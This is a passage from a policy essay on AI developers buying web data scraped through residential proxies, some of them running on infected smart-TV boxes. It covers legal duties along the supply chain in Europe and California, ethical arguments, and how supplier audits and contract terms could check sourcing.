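Police and prosecutors have pursued botnets, and television makers have acted against proxy apps that ask for consent. *LG to Ban Residential Proxies from Smart TV Apps* (Krebs, 2026) reports that LG announced its restrictions less than a month after Spur published its count. A manufacturer can move faster than a regulator because it controls its app store and does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. But it can change its policy at any time, and it cannot fine anyone or compensate customers.

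If the US Congress passed the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, disguised scraping could become riskier and demand for home IP addresses could fall. But the bill would not require anyone to ask device owners for permission.

### One dataset, from an infected box to a developer

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU code buys two million news articles as a ready-made dataset. The scraping company collected them through home internet connections supplied by a reseller, and some of those connections ran through infected television boxes. It also ignored several publishers' robots.txt files. The developer offers its model in Europe and California.

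| Party | Main duties | What those duties miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the infected boxes | Not to break into devices; in Europe, to obtain consent before installing software | Nothing important, but the person may be anonymous or abroad |
| Reseller | Not to lie to customers about its supply; data protection duties if it handles household addresses | It may have no software on the devices and no contact with their owners |
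| Scraping company | Copyright, rules on circumvention, and data protection for people named in the articles | The AI Act's copyright policy and training summary, which apply to AI developers |
| AI developer | The same duties for its own copies and use of personal data, plus a copyright policy and summaries in Europe and California | Whether device owners agreed to carry the articles |

A publisher that had opted out could sue the developer in Europe over copies made during training, but it would first have to find out about them. The EU summary might describe the data only as copyrighted English text from a private source. The California summary could reveal more if it named the dataset's source and disclosed that the developer had bought the data.

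The owner of an infected box would have a claim against whoever infected it, but none of the duties in the table would require the developer to ask how the articles reached the scraper. If the developer paid for the service knowing that it depended on hacked devices, it might be helping with a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that knowledge, so a developer with no duty to ask has less legal risk if it doesn't find out.

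If the developer had instead hired the same company to collect articles from sites the developer chose, the code's promises on robots.txt and circumvention would apply, and the EU summary would have to include the crawler and the main domains. In the United States, a court might treat the developer as having bypassed bot detection itself, as the judge in Reddit's case thought plausible of Perplexity. The publisher would be much better protected, but the owner of the television box would have no more protection than before.

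### The ethical case for asking

Even without a legal duty, a developer may owe something to people whose devices its suppliers used without permission. Some philosophers defend the beneficiary pays principle, which holds that those who gain from a wrong should help repair it, even if they did not commit it. In the example, the developer got its data more cheaply because the reseller didn't have to pay willing households.

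The gain from each household would be small. Suppose the articles required 100,000 gigabytes of traffic from 100,000 infected homes. At the lowest surveyed price of 49 cents per gigabyte, the connections would have cost $49,000, or 49 cents per home. Most owners would probably care more that nobody asked them and that their other devices were exposed. The developer could not repay them individually because no public record links data to households. It could do more good by leaving the supplier and helping to pay for finding and removing infected boxes.

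Developers who regularly buy scraped data fund the next round of collection with their payments. This weakens the defence that their purchases harmed nobody because the scraping was finished before they bought the dataset. The defence is fair for a single accidental purchase.

Developers have also had less excuse for ignorance since the IPIDEA, NetNut and XCPE cases became public. A developer that buys data from sites known to block scrapers has good reason to ask how its supplier got past the blocks. Asking is easy, but a strict duty to check the answer could favour the largest companies, because checking can be expensive and they can afford auditors. It would be fairer to expect more of a developer that spends millions on web data than of a university lab that buys one dataset.

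Consent from device owners does not prevent harm to small websites. ARIJ would have received just as many requests if every household had agreed and been paid. A responsible buyer would also need to ask how fast its supplier scrapes and whether it stops when a site struggles. Buying data can sometimes reduce this harm, because one well-run collection shared by many developers puts less strain on a site than separate scrapers do. But the choice of collection still matters. AIAL's researchers point to press reports that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most developers use, has ignored paywalls.

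### The case for access

Supporters of an open web object that strict sourcing rules could give a few companies control over public information. Many websites allow Google's crawler because they depend on search visitors, but they may block a new AI company that has nothing similar to offer. Without a residential proxy, that company may have no practical way to read the same pages.

This is a disadvantage, and site owners' wishes should not always prevail over the public interest in reading a page. But that interest justifies access to the page, not the use of somebody else's television without permission. A developer can make the same argument while paying for connections whose owners knowingly agreed to share them. Infected boxes may also hurt competition, because sellers who pay nothing for bandwidth can undercut those who pay willing households.

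Twenty-four organisations want a shared alternative and have signed a declaration, first agreed in Berlin in October 2026, that asks governments to treat crawling, storing and indexing the public web as European public infrastructure. Masanès (2026), in *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control*, explains that Internet Archive Europe signed because societies now keep their record on the web. A public crawler that identified itself could serve many developers without using home internet connections. Publishers might still block it, as some already block the Internet Archive, so it would need terms they could accept.

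There is also a strong case for allowing paid consent, because adults can decide to sell bandwidth they don't need, and a ban would take that income from people who understand the exchange. Gen's survey and the 2021 study of phone apps suggest that many people do not understand it, which supports clearer offers more than a ban. But paying the device owner does not secure consent from the rest of the household, the internet provider or the website.

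### What supplier checks could verify

American rules on conflict minerals address a similar problem by requiring many listed companies to investigate whether certain metals in their products helped to fund armed groups around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Auditors concentrate on smelters because ore from many mines passes through relatively few of them. Proxy gateways sit in a similar position between devices and customers, so an auditor could learn more from them than from a reseller or a finished dataset.

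An audit like PwC's of Bright Data can confirm that a consent procedure exists. An auditor could go further by choosing exit nodes at random and tracing each one to an app, a version of the consent screen and the date someone accepted it. Those records can be false, since whoever controls an infected television box can accept the screen. An auditor should also look for signs of fraud, such as thousands of acceptances from the same cheap model of box.

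A developer that rents proxy access can check a sample of its connections against lists of infected devices. If 1 percent of the network were infected and the lists included every infected device, a random sample of 100 connections would miss the infection about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss it about 5 percent of the time. If the lists included only one in five infected devices, the developer would need about 1,500 connections to reach the same 5 percent. The test costs little, but a clean result is only as reliable as the lists. A seller that knew about the test could also route it through its cleanest devices, so the developer should mix test requests with ordinary work.

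Someone who buys a finished dataset cannot test the connections used to collect it and has to rely on records. The most useful record would show whether the scraper fetched each page through a data centre, an IP address rented from an internet provider, or a household device. A scraping company that tries a home connection only after a site refuses its server already has to distinguish between the two. With this record, the buyer could reject pages fetched through household devices, or ask for evidence of consent for those pages alone. It should not ask for the households' IP addresses, because that would give another company information about the device owners. An independent auditor could hold the addresses instead.

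A contract can give a developer the right to check its supplier's sources, but the developer still has to do the checking. The developer could require the supplier to name every proxy company it uses, get approval before adding another, report any change in its sources within days, and allow audits at short notice. An annual certificate would not be enough, because a reseller can switch networks at any time.

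Many contracts require the supplier to cover the buyer's losses if the supplier breaks the law. This protects the buyer only if the supplier can pay, and it does not help device owners. A right to stop payment as soon as there is evidence of infected devices would put more pressure on the supplier, especially if a large customer used it.

Developers would have more reason to demand these terms if they had to disclose what they learned. The Commission has said it will review its training-summary form as experience grows. It could add a question about whether a supplier used household connections and how their owners agreed to that use. Developers could answer without naming the supplier, so their answers would not reveal the trade secret the form was designed to protect.
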